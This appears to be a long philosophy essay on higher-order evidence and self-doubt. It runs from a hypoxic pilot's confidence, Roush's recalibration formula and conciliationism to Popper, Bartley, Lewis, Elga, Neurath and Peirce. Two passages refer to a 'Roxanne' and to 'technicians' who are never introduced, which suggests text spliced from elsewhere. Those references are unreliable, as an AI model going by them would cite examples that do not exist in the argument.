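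Facts about Aisha's altitude are higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how well she is reasoning, and have no direct bearing on how much fuel is in the tank. The gauge readings still favour "enough" by 99 to 1, whatever her altitude. But she relies on her own calculation to know which answer they favour, and if pilots at this altitude do no better than chance, they are as likely to conclude "enough" when there is too little fuel as when there is plenty. Her conclusion therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, like the answer Reid would get by asking a man whether he is honest. If she had no opinion beforehand, she should be 99 per cent confident going by the readings, but only 50 per cent confident going by how often pilots in her position are right.

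Ordinary evidence doesn't usually create this conflict. Someone who learns that a red light is shining on a wall no longer has reason to think the wall is red, but she can still see that she judged sensibly before she knew about the light. Aisha has to wonder whether she judged sensibly in the first place. Her problem is also particular to her, because a colleague at sea level could look at the same readings, know her altitude, and remain confident that Aisha has enough fuel.

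### Why self-doubt can seem incoherent

It ought to be easy for Aisha to think that she may well be wrong. But the thought causes trouble if her degrees of belief obey the rules of probability and she knows exactly what they are. Suppose that she is more than 99 per cent confident that she has enough fuel, and certain that she is this confident. Now suppose that she also gives a probability of more than 5 per cent to the following claim:

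*I am more than 99 per cent confident that I have enough fuel, and I don't have enough.*

She is certain of the first half, so the whole claim is exactly as probable for her as the second half. She must therefore think it more than 5 per cent likely that she doesn't have enough fuel, which contradicts the assumption that she is more than 99 per cent confident that she does. The probability she gives to being wrong must always equal the probability she gives to not having enough fuel, so she can't use it as a separate reason to change her mind.

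Sherrilyn Roush's *Epistemic Self-Doubt*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, concludes that Aisha seems to have three bad options. She can admit that she is unreliable, which gives her a reason to revise her belief but makes her incoherent. She can revise her belief without admitting that she is unreliable, and so without a reason. Or she can stay coherent by ignoring what she knows about her altitude.

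Andy Egan and Adam Elga suggested in 2005 that people in this position should revise their beliefs without believing that they are *currently* unreliable. One of their examples is a teacher whose memory is getting worse. If he has taken this into account, he is 90 per cent confident that a student's name is Sarah, where he would once have been 99 per cent confident. Overhearing someone call her Kate should then lower his confidence much more than it would have before. Roush objects that this skips the step in question, which is how his failing memory gives him a reason to go from 99 to 90.

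### Roush's recalibration formula

Roush's solution is to distinguish a person's confidence in a claim from the objective probability that the claim is true when she is that confident. Psychologists estimate this probability by comparing how confident people are with how often they are right. They find, for example, that very confident eyewitnesses tend to be overconfident. If it rains on only 70 per cent of the days for which a forecaster is 90 per cent confident of rain, she should lower her confidence to 70 per cent the next time she feels 90 per cent sure.

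In symbols, let P be a person's own confidence and PR the objective probability. The formula, which Roush calls Cal, is:

P(q | P(q) = x and PR(q | P(q) = x) = y) = y

Cal is the principle that if you have confidence *x* in a claim, and such claims have an objective probability *y* of being true when you have confidence *x* in them, then your confidence should be *y*. It follows from the assumptions that your confidence should obey the rules of probability and that it should match what you take the objective probabilities to be. David Lewis called a version of the second assumption the Principal Principle.

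Aisha can now say, without contradicting herself, that she is 99 per cent confident and that she thinks people with her confidence, at her altitude, are right half the time. The rules of probability alone don't connect these two figures, as long as she isn't completely certain of both her confidence and her reliability. But her confidence conflicts with the objective probability as she sees it, so by Cal she should lower her confidence to 50 per cent.

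People often know less about their own reliability than Aisha does. Roush (2017), in *Bayesian Re-Calibration*, considers a pilot who is 99 per cent confident that she has enough fuel and knows only that half of the people at 10,500 feet get hypoxia. She has a 50 per cent chance of being unimpaired, in which case 99 per cent is the right figure. If she is impaired, she has no idea in which direction she has gone wrong, so the objective probability could be anything from 0 to 1, with an average of one half. Her new confidence should be:

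(0.5 × 0.99) + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.745

This figure is higher than Aisha's because half of pilots getting hypoxia is less worrying than half of pilots getting the answer wrong. With a 70 per cent chance of impairment, it would be about 65 per cent.

The strongest version of Hume's argument repeats this calculation, but that counts the same altimeter reading more than once. If the pilot discounts her new figure of 74.5 per cent in the same way, and then keeps discounting the result, her confidence falls to about 62 per cent, then 56, then 53, and approaches 50, which is Hume's point of indifference. But the figure of 74.5 per cent already allows for the risk of hypoxia. To discount it again, she would need new evidence, such as a study showing that pilots underestimate this risk.

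Evidence about your reliability doesn't always call for less confidence. People who learn that they are usually underconfident should become more confident. Disagreement needn't lower your confidence either when the other person is obviously wrong. If a friend who is normally as good at arithmetic as you are calculates that you each owe $500 for an ordinary dinner, you can conclude that he made a mistake without doubting your own answer.

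Roush admits that nobody could collect enough evidence to be certain how reliable they are about a particular claim in particular circumstances. The pilot also has to do Roush's calculation when she may be short of oxygen, but it is easier than the fuel calculation, and she could have done it before take-off.

### Lowering confidence, ignoring the doubt or splitting the levels

Some philosophers don't think that Aisha should lower her confidence at all. The main options are:

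| Response | Confidence that she has enough fuel | Confidence that her readings support this |
|---|---|---|
| Lower her confidence | about 50% | about 50% |
| Ignore the doubt | 99% | high |
| Split the levels | 99% | about 50% |

In *Rationality for the Self-Aware*, Christensen defends lowering confidence. Otherwise a pilot could argue that hypoxia can't have affected her, because the readings show she has enough fuel and that is exactly what she concluded. Christensen's remedy is a principle called Independence, under which people shouldn't rely on a piece of their reasoning when judging how reliable it is.

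The drawback is that Aisha has to set aside good evidence. This is clearest in logic. In another of Christensen's examples, a pilot knows that Karla's birthday is in May if and only if Kayla's isn't, and that either Kayla has a May birthday or the twins Layla and Lola do. She works out that Karla's birthday isn't in May unless Layla's is. Then she learns that she may have hypoxia and becomes less confident in her conclusion, though not in either premise. But by the rules of probability, a conclusion can't be less probable than the premises that entail it, taken together. Christensen accepts that the pilot will fall short of ideal rationality whatever she does, but thinks that lowering her confidence is clearly the better choice.

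Another objection is that lowering confidence treats good and bad reasoners alike. Suppose that Anton and Ana draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence, and only Anton has understood it. Both then learn that people in their condition are right 60 per cent of the time. If each becomes 60 per cent confident in their own conclusion, Ana seems to end up in as good a position as Anton despite her mistake. Christensen replies that Anton is still more rational overall, because he got every step right. Critics also argue that a rule requiring people to respond to such doubts could require them to give up the rule itself.

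Some philosophers, including Declan Smithies, favour ignoring the doubt. Smithies argues that an ideally rational person would always know what her evidence supports. But this gives little guidance to people who aren't ideally rational. Aisha can't tell from the inside whether she did the sum correctly, and she would be reckless to set off for Hawaii with a plane full of passengers on the assumption that she did.

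Maria Lasonen-Aarnio and others defend splitting the levels, which looks like a compromise. On this view, evidence about fuel should settle what Aisha believes about fuel, and evidence about her reasoning should settle what she believes about her reasoning. She should then believe both that she has enough fuel and that her evidence may well not support that belief. Philosophers call this combination epistemic akrasia, after the Greek word for acting against one's better judgement.

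Sophie Horowitz objected in 2014 that epistemic akrasia leads to absurd conclusions, as both Stanford Encyclopedia articles explain. If Aisha is sure that she has enough fuel but thinks her evidence probably doesn't show it, she has to conclude that her belief is true by luck. If hypoxia led her to the belief, she might even conclude that she was lucky to have hypoxia. If she reasoned this way often enough, she could count each such belief as a success, credit herself with an excellent record, and decide that her reasoning was never impaired. She would also bet on reaching Hawaii at odds that she thinks her evidence doesn't support.

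This is a strong objection to splitting the levels in Aisha's case, but epistemic akrasia isn't always irrational. In an example from Timothy Williamson, Chloe glances at a clock with no numbers, whose minute hand jumps from one minute to the next. The hand is at 20 minutes past, but she can't see its position exactly. Suppose her evidence supports 60 per cent confidence in the true position and 20 per cent in each of the minutes next to it. She is 60 per cent confident that the hand is at 20, but she knows that if it is at 19 or 21, her evidence supports only 20 per cent confidence in 20. On average, she expects the right confidence to be (0.6 × 0.6) + (0.4 × 0.2), or 44 per cent. She shouldn't lower her confidence to 44 per cent, because 60 per cent is too high only when the hand isn't at 20.

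In *Higher-Order Uncertainty*, Dorst (2018) argues that if people can be rationally unsure how confident they should be, then epistemic akrasia can be rational. He uses himself as an example of someone who is unsure. He is confident of the paper's thesis because he has good arguments for it, but he felt the same way about earlier papers whose arguments turned out to be weak.

Horowitz allows for cases like the clock, where people can predict how the conclusion their evidence supports will differ from the truth. Aisha knows of no such pattern. If her readings don't support "enough", she has no reason to think that the tank is full anyway. She should therefore lower her confidence by an amount that depends on what she knows about pilots at her altitude.

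### Schoenfield's challenge

In *Deferring to Doubt*, Schoenfield asks why people who accept doubts about their own reasoning don't end up doubting everything. Suppose a detective has two equally likely suspects. After a long night with the evidence, she concludes that Lucy is the thief. Her partner, whom she has good reason to trust, then tells her that her late-night conclusions have always been confident but no more accurate than chance. Many philosophers think she should return to 50 per cent confidence that Lucy is guilty. If she sets aside the night's reasoning, nothing else would lead her back to her belief about Lucy.

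People can sometimes recover a belief they have set aside. Someone who wonders whether she left the stove on may remember cleaning it just before she went out, and so recover her belief that it is off. But if she sets aside all her reliance on induction, she can't recover her belief that the sun will rise tomorrow, and she goes on believing it anyway. Schoenfield asks what justifies giving up the belief about Lucy and keeping the one about the sun.

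Christensen and Katia Vavova answer that her partner's report gives the detective a good independent reason to think she is wrong. Someone who sets aside induction has no independent reason to think that the sun will rise, but also none to think that it won't. On their view, people should revise their beliefs when they have independent evidence that they have erred, but needn't merely because they lack independent evidence that they have reasoned well.

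Schoenfield replies that this principle will never look well motivated to someone trying to decide whether to give in to a doubt. If the detective is still using the night's reasoning, she has strong evidence that Lucy did it, and therefore strong evidence that this was one of the nights when she got it right. If she has already set that reasoning aside, she will favour going back to 50 per cent. But by the same standard, someone who has already set aside induction will favour giving up her belief about the sun. There is no neutral position from which to choose between these starting points. Schoenfield concludes that deliberation aimed at the truth can't settle when to give in to doubt.

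Schoenfield suggests that our habits of doubt may instead resemble those of a robot on Mars. Its designer might program it to distrust its calculations when its battery is low, but not to worry about why it has so many beliefs about Earth, which it has never visited. Evolution may similarly have made people sensitive to errors they were likely to make. But as Schoenfield says, this explanation is plausible only to people who aren't already doubting induction or the external world.

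No argument will persuade a detective who insists on using the night's reasoning to defend itself. But she has a reason to distrust that defence, apart from any wish to avoid scepticism. She is checking her conclusion against itself, as Roxanne did with her fuel gauge, so she could have said she got it right tonight whoever she had accused. Schoenfield could answer that this objection already sets aside what the evidence shows about Lucy. It does, but the detective would surely set it aside too if a colleague with the same record offered the same defence.

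This reason for doubt doesn't spread to everything, because it depends on other beliefs. The detective relies on her partner's honesty, the record of her old cases and the arithmetic showing that record is no better than chance. If she doubts all of these too, she no longer has any evidence that her late-night reasoning is bad. Elga makes a similar point about morality: someone who sets aside all her moral beliefs won't have enough left to judge whether they were reliable. It is harder to say how far a doubt can spread before it undermines the evidence for it. And a sceptic who demands independent proof of reliability doesn't need evidence of error. But people whose doubt does start from such evidence can usually investigate it. Aisha can measure her blood oxygen with a pulse oximeter, or read her gauges over the radio to someone at sea level.

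## Rules for correcting beliefs, applied to themselves

Aisha followed a rule for correcting beliefs when she lowered her confidence because she had reason to doubt her reasoning. Another rule is to accept only what argument or experience supports. People arrived at both rules by reasoning, which sometimes goes wrong, so the rules ought to apply to themselves. But the first rule gives strange results when somebody doubts it, and it is hard to find an argument or experience that supports the second.

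### Popper's faith in reason

Karl Popper, the Austrian-born philosopher of science, discussed the demand for support in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He called it "uncritical or comprehensive rationalism", which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes as the view that people should accept only what reason or experience can prove. His argument against it is short:

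1. Comprehensive rationalists discard every assumption that neither argument nor experience can support.
2. Neither argument nor experience can support comprehensive rationalism.
3. So comprehensive rationalists should discard comprehensive rationalism.

Step 2 needs defending, because we could presumably collect evidence that people who ask for support make fewer mistakes. Popper answered that arguments and evidence impress only people who already take them seriously, so no argument can have persuaded anyone to start taking them seriously. He concluded that rationalists have to admit to an "irrational faith in reason".

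This argument moves rather quickly from what could persuade an outsider to what could support the view. On Boghossian's distinction, a reason may justify a belief even if it can't persuade anyone who doubts it. But any such reason for trusting arguments would itself be an argument, and Popper didn't want to rely on circular reasoning.

He didn't think the choice was arbitrary, however. He saw it as a moral decision, which people should make after considering where each option leads. He thought that people who put feeling above argument will tend to settle disputes by force, while those who argue have to treat an opponent as someone who might be right. These are practical reasons for being a rationalist, and they leave open whether reasoning leads to the truth.

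Popper's admission was also useful to his opponents, as William Warren Bartley, an American philosopher who had studied with him, described in *The Retreat to Commitment* (1962). Protestant theologians were arguing that everybody has to start from some commitment they can't defend, so rationalists, who commit themselves to reason, can't criticize Christians for committing themselves to Christ. Bartley called this the *tu quoque* ("you too") argument and pointed out that it protects every other commitment equally well, however vicious.

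### Bartley's answer

Bartley thought that Popper and the theologians both wrongly assumed that a reasonable person must justify her positions. Anyone who tries to do so ends up with an infinite regress, a circular argument or an unproved assumption, and the last of these looks like faith. Bartley gave up on justification and defined a rationalist as someone who holds all her positions open to criticism, including her standards of criticism and this kind of rationalism itself. She asks whether a position contradicts itself, whether it conflicts with observation or well-tested theories, and whether it solves the problem it was proposed to solve. He called this view comprehensively critical rationalism, and later pancritical rationalism.

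Unlike the demand for support, Bartley's rule seems to pass its own test. Nobody has to justify it, and anyone can hold it open to criticism. Bartley described what would refute it, which is an argument showing that rationalists need some position they can't criticise. If he is right, the theologian can no longer say "you too", because the rationalist hasn't put anything beyond criticism.

Agassi, another of Popper's former students, sees a choice between accepting an irrational axiom and lowering the standard of rationality. Bertrand Russell chose the first when he recommended accepting some principle of induction on faith, hoping it would be enough to justify science. Agassi prefers to lower the standard from proof to criticism, since the sceptics had already shown that nobody could meet the old one. Miller (2007) goes further and calls it a simple, ancient mistake to think that justification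 matters to rationality at all. On this view, people should ask how to expose the shortcomings of their theories instead of what those theories rest on.

It is hard to do without justification completely, though. According to Antoni Diller's *Pancritical rationalism*, Bartley thought that people should abandon a position if the argument supporting it turns out to be invalid. Diller objects that only someone who thinks positions need support would do that, and that everyone else should wait until somebody derives a falsehood from the position. Diller once preferred Bartley's view to Popper's, but in *My interest in Popper and Bartley* he recalls rereading both in 2008 and deciding that Bartley had misinterpreted some of Popper's main ideas.

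Diller's stricter policy has the awkward consequence that people can keep beliefs that contradict each other's. Suppose I believe the number of stars in the galaxy is even and my neighbour believes it is odd. Nobody can derive a known falsehood from either belief, so neither of us has to give ours up. The obvious complaint is that we have no reason for what we believe, which is a complaint about justification. Bartley's inconsistency, if it is one, seems more sensible than the policy Diller recommends.

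### Can Bartley's rule lose?

John Watkins, a colleague of Popper's at the London School of Economics, objected in 1969 that Bartley's position was suspiciously safe. Its defender can rebut a weak argument against it and treat a strong one as confirming his claim that the position is open to criticism. A view whose defender wins either way looks like the kind of dogma that Popper had spent his career attacking.

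Bartley replied that he had already said what would refute him. His position is that a rationalist can hold *everything* open to criticism. A good argument against that position would show only that one thing is open to criticism, which doesn't establish that everything is. The same argument might also show that the position is false. For example, a critic could try to show that nobody can criticise the laws of logic.

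That example matters because criticism depends on logic. When we derive a false conclusion from a theory and reject the theory, we rely on the rule that a valid argument with a false conclusion has at least one false premise. Bartley granted that people can't revise this part of logic while arguing critically. But he distinguished between what an activity presupposes and what a person is committed to, since people can always stop arguing. His concession resembles Nagel's claim that nobody can suspend judgement about all reasoning while weighing reasons, and it has a similar drawback. If no argument could ever count against a piece of logic, it is a little misleading to say that arguers hold it open to criticism.

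The American philosopher John Post turned the worry into a formal paradox in 1972. It uses two statements:

- **A:** Every position is open to criticism.
- **B:** A is open to criticism.

The argument then goes roughly as follows:

1. A implies B, so an argument showing that B is false would also show that A is false.
2. But an argument showing that A is false would be a criticism of A, and so would show that B is true.
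3. So any argument showing that B is false would also show that B is true.
4. So nobody can successfully criticise B.
5. So B is a position that isn't open to criticism, and A is false.

Bartley compared this to the liar paradox ("this sentence is false"). Self-referential statements also cause trouble for theories of truth, and logicians have ways of restricting them. Bartley also stressed that he was describing an attitude people take towards their positions, which isn't quite the same as a logical property of sentences.

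The argument depends on what "open to criticism" means. If it means that someone could show the position to be false, then no true statement is open to criticism, and A was untenable from the start. If it means only that someone could raise a serious objection that deserves an answer, then B can be open to criticism even though it is true. Post's own paradox is such an objection. On the second reading, step 5 doesn't follow from step 4.

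David Miller replied differently in *Critical Rationalism* (1994), arguing that a position people can criticise may have consequences they can't. "It is raining" implies "either it is raining or it isn't", and it doesn't matter that no weather report could refute the second statement. Someone who holds B only because it follows from A can test A, and if A fails she loses her reason for asserting B. Miller gives up the literal claim that every statement is open to criticism, but he keeps the point Bartley needed against the theologians, that a rationalist doesn't shield any of her positions from argument.

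Bartley's rule therefore survives both attacks, though perhaps in a weaker form than he first gave it. But its survival is only limited evidence that reasoning can be trusted, because a position can survive either because it is true or because its critics have poor standards. A community of astrologers could hold astrology open to criticism but accept only criticism based on astrology, and astrology might then survive for centuries.

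### Doubting the rule about doubt

For philosophers, the most familiar reason to apply Aisha's rule is disagreement. Conciliationists hold that if someone as well informed and able as you reaches a different conclusion, you should move some way towards it. Other philosophers who are just as well informed and able think conciliationism is false, so conciliationists should, by their own rule, move some way towards rejecting it.

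In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on higher-order evidence, a man called Sam accepts a rule of this kind. Suppose that he learns how many good philosophers reject it. He then seems to go round in a circle:

1. He has reason to doubt the reasoning that led him to the rule, so by the rule he should stop believing it.
2. Having stopped, he sees no need to lower his confidence in anything because of such doubts, so he restores the beliefs that he had weakened.
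3. One of these is his belief in the rule, which he gave up only because the rule required it. He believes it again.
4. The other philosophers still disagree with him, so he returns to step 1.

Sam goes in a circle only because his grounds for doubting the rule give him no reason to doubt it unless he follows it. If he had instead found a flaw in the argument for the rule, the flaw would still be there after he dropped the rule, and he could stay at step 2.

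Degrees of belief make the circle less abrupt without removing the oddity. In an example from Christensen (2013), in *Epistemic Modesty Defended*, which develops an argument by Brian Weatherson, Connie is 99 per cent confident of conciliationism. Steadman, whose judgement she respects as much as her own, is equally confident that people should stick to their own assessment of the arguments. Connie duly drops to 50 per cent. But she now thinks there is an even chance that Steadman's view is right, and on his view she should have stayed at 99. If she weights each recommendation by how likely she thinks it is to be correct, her confidence becomes:

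(0.5 × 0.50) + (0.5 × 0.99) = 0.745

Now that conciliationism looks more likely again, she should give its recommendation more weight, which takes her down to about 62 per cent. Further rounds take her to 68, then 65, then 67. Matt Weiner pointed out that there is a figure at which she can stop. If we write *c* for her confidence and round her original 99 per cent up to certainty, she can stop when:

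c = (c × 0.5) + ((1 − c) × 1), so c = 2/3

Christensen still thinks something has gone wrong. The more likely Connie thinks conciliationism is to be true, the more weight she gives to the lower figure, and so the *less* confident of it she becomes. He blames the averaging. Conciliationism by itself required her only to lower her confidence from 99 to 50, and the problem arose when she used her new doubts to decide which rule to follow.

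### Lewis on methods that recommend a rival

Some philosophers think the difficulty extends beyond averaging, and that no coherent method could ever lead its user to reject it. The argument goes back to Lewis's *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971). An inductive method is a systematic way of deciding how confident to be based on evidence. People can use one to estimate many things, including the accuracy of inductive methods. In Lewis's terms, a method recommends whichever method is most accurate by its own estimates, and it is immodest if it recommends itself.

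Lewis compares inductive methods to consumer magazines that review other consumer magazines. Suppose the editors of *Consumer Bulletin* advise their readers to buy *Consumer Reports* instead. Nobody can then fully trust *Consumer Bulletin*, because trusting it means taking its advice to trust another magazine.

He worked out the details for a family of methods that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had devised. Suppose Ida draws ten balls from a very large bag of red and white balls, and seven are red. To predict the next ball, she adds imaginary draws, half red and half white, to the real ones. If she adds two, the probability of red is (7 + 1) ÷ (10 + 2), or 67 per cent. The more imaginary draws she adds, the less the real ones affect her prediction.

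Ida wants to know how many to add. Following Carnap, Lewis scored each method by its average squared error in estimating the proportions of the colours from samples. That error depends on what is really in the bag, which Ida doesn't know, so she has to estimate it, and she needs one of the methods to do so. For her ten draws, Lewis's formula gives these results:

| Imaginary draws in the method Ida uses | Probability that the next ball is red | Number of imaginary draws it recommends |
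|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 4.6 |
| 4.6 | 64% | 6.4 |
| 6.4 | 62% | 7.8 |
| 14 | 58% | 14 |

If Ida trusts the method with two imaginary draws and wants the smallest error, she should switch to the method with 4.6. If she then trusts that one, she should switch again. She can stop only when she reaches the method with 14, which has the smallest error by its own estimates. Lewis called such a method immodest and proved that, whatever the sample, exactly one method in Carnap's family is immodest. He therefore called immodesty a necessary condition for stable trust.

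An immodest method, one that doesn't recommend a rival over itself, isn't necessarily trustworthy. Suppose that Ida has drawn a single ball, and it is red. The only immodest method in Carnap's family then adds no imaginary draws, which would make her certain that the next ball is red too. If she hasn't drawn any balls, the immodest method makes her certain that any two balls in the bag are the same colour. Lewis considered this clearly unreasonable. He suspected that squared error was the wrong measure of accuracy here, or that Carnap's family was too small, rather than concluding that people should trust methods that recommend a rival.

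Much worse methods are immodest too. Lewis mentions a crystal gazer who asks her ball whether crystal gazing is reliable and sees the answer "Yes". Counter-induction predicts that past patterns will not continue, so by its own rule its past failures are a reason to expect success. A stubborn person who never changes her mind because of disagreement will not become less stubborn because people disagree with her stubbornness. Lewis's test can give us a reason to leave a method that recommends a rival, but it doesn't help us choose between a scientist and a crystal gazer who both pass.

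### Elga's exemption

Elga (2007), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, used an argument adapted from Lewis and Hartry Field to reject conciliationism in its unrestricted form. He takes two methods, M and N, that give different instructions for the same experiences:

1. By method M, anyone who sees lightning and then a rainbow should adopt belief X.
2. By method N, anyone who sees lightning and then a rainbow should adopt belief Y, which is incompatible with X.
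3. By method M, anyone who sees lightning should switch to method N.

Someone who follows M and sees lightning and then a rainbow should therefore adopt both X and Y, which is impossible. Elga says that conciliationism has the same defect, since in some circumstances it requires people to abandon it for a competitor. Merely becoming unsure which view is right doesn't help, because that should also change how they respond to later disagreements. "There is no good reply," he writes in the version in Feldman and Warfield's *Disagreement* (2010).

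Elga's solution is to conciliate about nearly everything except how to respond to disagreement. He argues that this exception isn't special pleading. He imagines a reader complaining that *Consumer Reports*, so rigorous about toasters, has ranked itself first among consumer magazines for 28 years running. The editors can answer that they offer their toaster advice as good advice, and can't consistently add that somebody else's contrary advice is better. Elga thinks that any fundamental method, meaning one that no other method governs or evaluates, must likewise be dogmatic about its own correctness to be consistent.

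The argument still allows people to give up any particular rule when the evidence goes against it. For example, a plan to use M until there is lightning and N afterwards is consistent, as long as it leaves out M's instruction about rainbows after lightning. But people can't follow a complete plan for responding to evidence if it also requires them to depart from it. Bartley's rationalist can accept this, since she never promised to criticise her positions without using any standards.

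But Elga wants to exempt one particular, controversial rule. Christensen asks how someone who follows Elga's advice should explain her confidence in that rule. She arrived at it by the same sort of philosophical reasoning that she distrusts on other topics, and she knows that many philosophers she respects reject it. She could suppose that she reasons unusually well on this topic or that she got lucky, but she has no evidence for either, so she seems to have made what Bartley calls a commitment.

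Maria Lasonen-Aarnio's work, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests another difficulty. If some rule has to be beyond doubt, we can ask why it should be the rule about doubt and not the ordinary rules for weighing evidence. If the ordinary rules were beyond doubt, Aisha could go on trusting her fuel calculation at any altitude. *Conciliationism and the Peer-undermining Problem* (Gausselin, 2024) argues that conciliationists also face a second, similarly structured problem, which most answers to the first don't solve.

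### Following a rule while doubting it

Christensen also thinks that Elga's argument proves too much. Suppose I think about a complex question for ten minutes and make up my mind. I then learn that many people, most of them cleverer than I am, have thought about it long and hard and unanimously reached the opposite conclusion. Surely I should become less confident. But people could disagree in the same way about this very modest principle, so Elga's argument would refute it as well. It would even refute the principle that people should trust a belief less when they learn that someone drugged and brainwashed them into holding it.

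He finds the weak point in an unstated premise, that my confidence in a theory has to fit my opinion about which rules are correct. Suppose the arguments make me 90 per cent confident of some philosophical theory, and conciliationism requires me to go down to 52 per cent because so many experts disagree. Then I become unsure about conciliationism too. This doubt seems to be a reason to go back above 52, and so break the rule, but conciliationism requires that only if the premise is true. If I stay at 52 while doubting the rule, I have obeyed it completely.

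So a rule can bind people who reasonably doubt it, just as a patient who doubts that she needs her tablets may still need them.

This reply creates a problem for Christensen, however, because the premise he rejects looks a lot like the reason for lowering one's confidence. If Aisha's beliefs don't have to reflect her doubts about whether they are reasonable, those doubts give her no reason not to fly to Hawaii. In 2013 Christensen accepted that the conflict was real. He thought that people should take evidence of their own errors seriously and that their beliefs should fit their views about what is reasonable, but that in some situations they can't do both. He didn't think this showed that either ideal was mistaken.

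Other philosophers have tried to avoid the conflict by following the rule without believing it. Bryan Frances suspends judgement about whether his version of the rule is true, but follows it because he thinks it is close to the truth. Christensen answers that the rule's opponents also deny that it is close to the truth, so someone who stays confident of this is ignoring the same disagreement that made her suspend judgement.

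Christensen (2026) returns to the problem in *Thoroughly Modest Believing* and gives a better answer. Modini, a beginner in philosophy, follows a rule like Aisha's. She meets some senior students who hold that a rational person sticks to her own judgement and ignores evidence that she is fallible. She has good reason to think they know more about rationality than she does, so she comes to believe that they are probably right. But she still lowers her confidence whenever she has reason to distrust her thinking. When one of them laughs at her for this, she replies that ignoring her fallibility would leave her with inaccurate beliefs, and that she cares more about being accurate than about being rational.

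Modini's position also seems to satisfy Lewis's requirement, which concerns accuracy. A method can meet it by recommending the beliefs that its user expects to be most accurate, even if she doubts that they are rational. Christensen points out that Elga's demand for certainty that the rule is correct is considerably stronger.

He doesn't think expected accuracy can be the whole explanation, though, because philosophers disagree about how to measure the accuracy of a degree of belief. Suppose I know that a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, so I am 60 per cent confident of heads on the next toss. If we score an error by its distance from the truth, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0, my expected error is (0.6 × 0.4) + (0.4 × 0.6), or 0.48. I could reduce it to 0.40 by becoming certain of heads, which would be absurd. If we square the distances, my expected error is 0.24, and certainty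 would raise it to 0.40. The squared measure gives the sensible answer, but someone who had never heard of it, or had been taught to reject it, should still be 60 per cent confident.

Christensen's final explanation doesn't rely on measures of accuracy. Someone in Aisha's position should become less confident because people short of oxygen often get such calculations wrong. She should do so even if she has never heard of rationality, or holds a theory on which staying confident is rational. Usually, evidence that a belief is irrational is also evidence that the thinking behind it tends to go wrong, and in those cases we should revise the belief. But when Modini accepts the senior students' theory, she learns only that her lowered confidence doesn't meet their definition of "rational", not that the thinking behind it tends to go wrong.

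This seems right about doubts over what rationality is, but it doesn't cover every doubt about the rule. Suppose Modini kept a record of her answers to checkable questions and found that she did worse whenever she gave way to self-doubt, perhaps because she was usually right the first time. That would be evidence that the rule was leading her into error, and she would have good reason to change how she applied it. She also wouldn't get caught in Sam's circle, because she would still have the record after dropping the rule. If she had exempted the rule from doubt, as Elga recommends, she would have had to disregard the record.

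## Improving a way of reasoning from the inside

If Modini repaired her rule about self-doubt, she would rely on the rest of her beliefs, including her memory and her arithmetic. She could check those too, but only by relying on other beliefs. Otto Neurath, an Austrian philosopher and economist, compared people in this position to sailors who have to rebuild their ship on the open sea because they can never take it apart in a dry dock.

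### Neurath's ship

*Neurath's Ship Metaphor* (Zovko and Renić, 2024) describes how Neurath used the comparison several times. In the 1913 version, the sailors repair the ship with planks they have on board, changing its shape as they go. In 1921 he added that whenever they remove a beam, they must replace it at once, using the rest of the ship for support. He also let them pick up driftwood, so they were no longer limited to the materials they set out with.

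The best-known version comes from an argument in the early 1930s within the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists. Some members hoped to base science on reports of experience that needed no checking. Neurath thought scientists had to be able to check these reports too. In his example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Otto Neurath*, Otto reports at 3:17 that at 3:16 he said to himself that he had seen a table in the room at 3:15. Otto might have been hallucinating. If his report conflicts with a good theory, scientists may decide to reject the report and keep the theory.

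Zovko and Renić object that Neurath knew nothing about ships, because a ship sinks if sailors take a plank out of its hull at sea. This is a little strong, since naval carpenters did plug shot holes during battles, but some parts of reasoning can't be set aside even briefly. Someone who stopped using modus ponens while she examined it would have trouble drawing any conclusion from the examination, so she has to examine it while still using it.

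I think a bigger difficulty with Neurath's comparison is that sailors can see water coming in, while people may have no such sign that their beliefs are false. Neurath called a statement correct if it fits with the statements that scientists have already brought into harmony, but beliefs can fit together very well and still be false. His comparison explains how people could replace nearly all their beliefs a few at a time, but it gives no reason to expect the new ones to be truer.

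### Peirce on self-correction

The American philosopher and scientist Charles Sanders Peirce wrote in 1898 that any kind of inquiry has a "vital power of self-correction" (quoted by Bakalis (2010) in *Philosophical and Historical Dimensions of Charles S. Peirce's Self-Corrective Thesis (SCT)*). He thought this power also justified induction, because a conclusion may be wrong at any given stage, but people who keep applying the same method must eventually correct it.

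Improving a way of reasoning from the inside is most plausible for sampling. Suppose half the beans in a very large sack are white, and someone who doesn't know this draws beans at random to estimate the proportion. Just by drawing more beans, she can reduce her typical error from about 5 percentage points after 100 beans to about half a point after 10,000.

If her draws are biased, though, more of them won't help. Peirce considered what happens when part of a population is twice as likely as the rest to end up in the sample. If white beans are twice as likely to come out of the sack, and half the beans are white, her estimate will settle at two thirds, and she will grow more and more confident of it. Peirce pointed out that such a bias distorts the estimate less when the true proportion is near 0 or 1. In a sack with 95 per cent white beans, she would settle at about 97. He also suggested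 taking a second sample in a different way, since it would probably be off in a different direction, and trusting the result if the two nearly agree. This is good advice for the same reason that the technicians needed instruments with different weaknesses. But the correction then comes from changing the method, whereas Peirce had promised it to people who kept using the same one.

Larry Laudan, an American philosopher of science, raised a different problem in *Peirce and the trivialization of the self-corrective thesis* (1981). An experiment can refute a theory without supplying a better one, whereas new draws that show an estimate of 70 per cent is too high also supply a better estimate. Eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning metals gave off a substance called phlogiston, yet the metals got heavier. This was evidence against the theory, but it didn't reveal the existence of oxygen,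 and some chemists supposed instead that phlogiston had negative weight. Laudan concluded that Peirce had set out to show that all the methods of science correct themselves, had shown it only for estimates of proportions, and then wrote as if he had shown it for the rest.

Bakalis answers that Peirce did explain where new theories come from, which is that people guess them, in a step Peirce called abduction. Peirce noted that trillions of hypotheses might explain a puzzling fact and that scientists usually find the right one after a few dozen guesses, so he thought they must have some instinct for guessing right. Bakalis follows Lavoisier through four successive hypotheses on the way to the oxygen theory. But the history of science mostly covers puzzles that people solved, and if everyone has guessed wrong on many others, nobody knows to count them.

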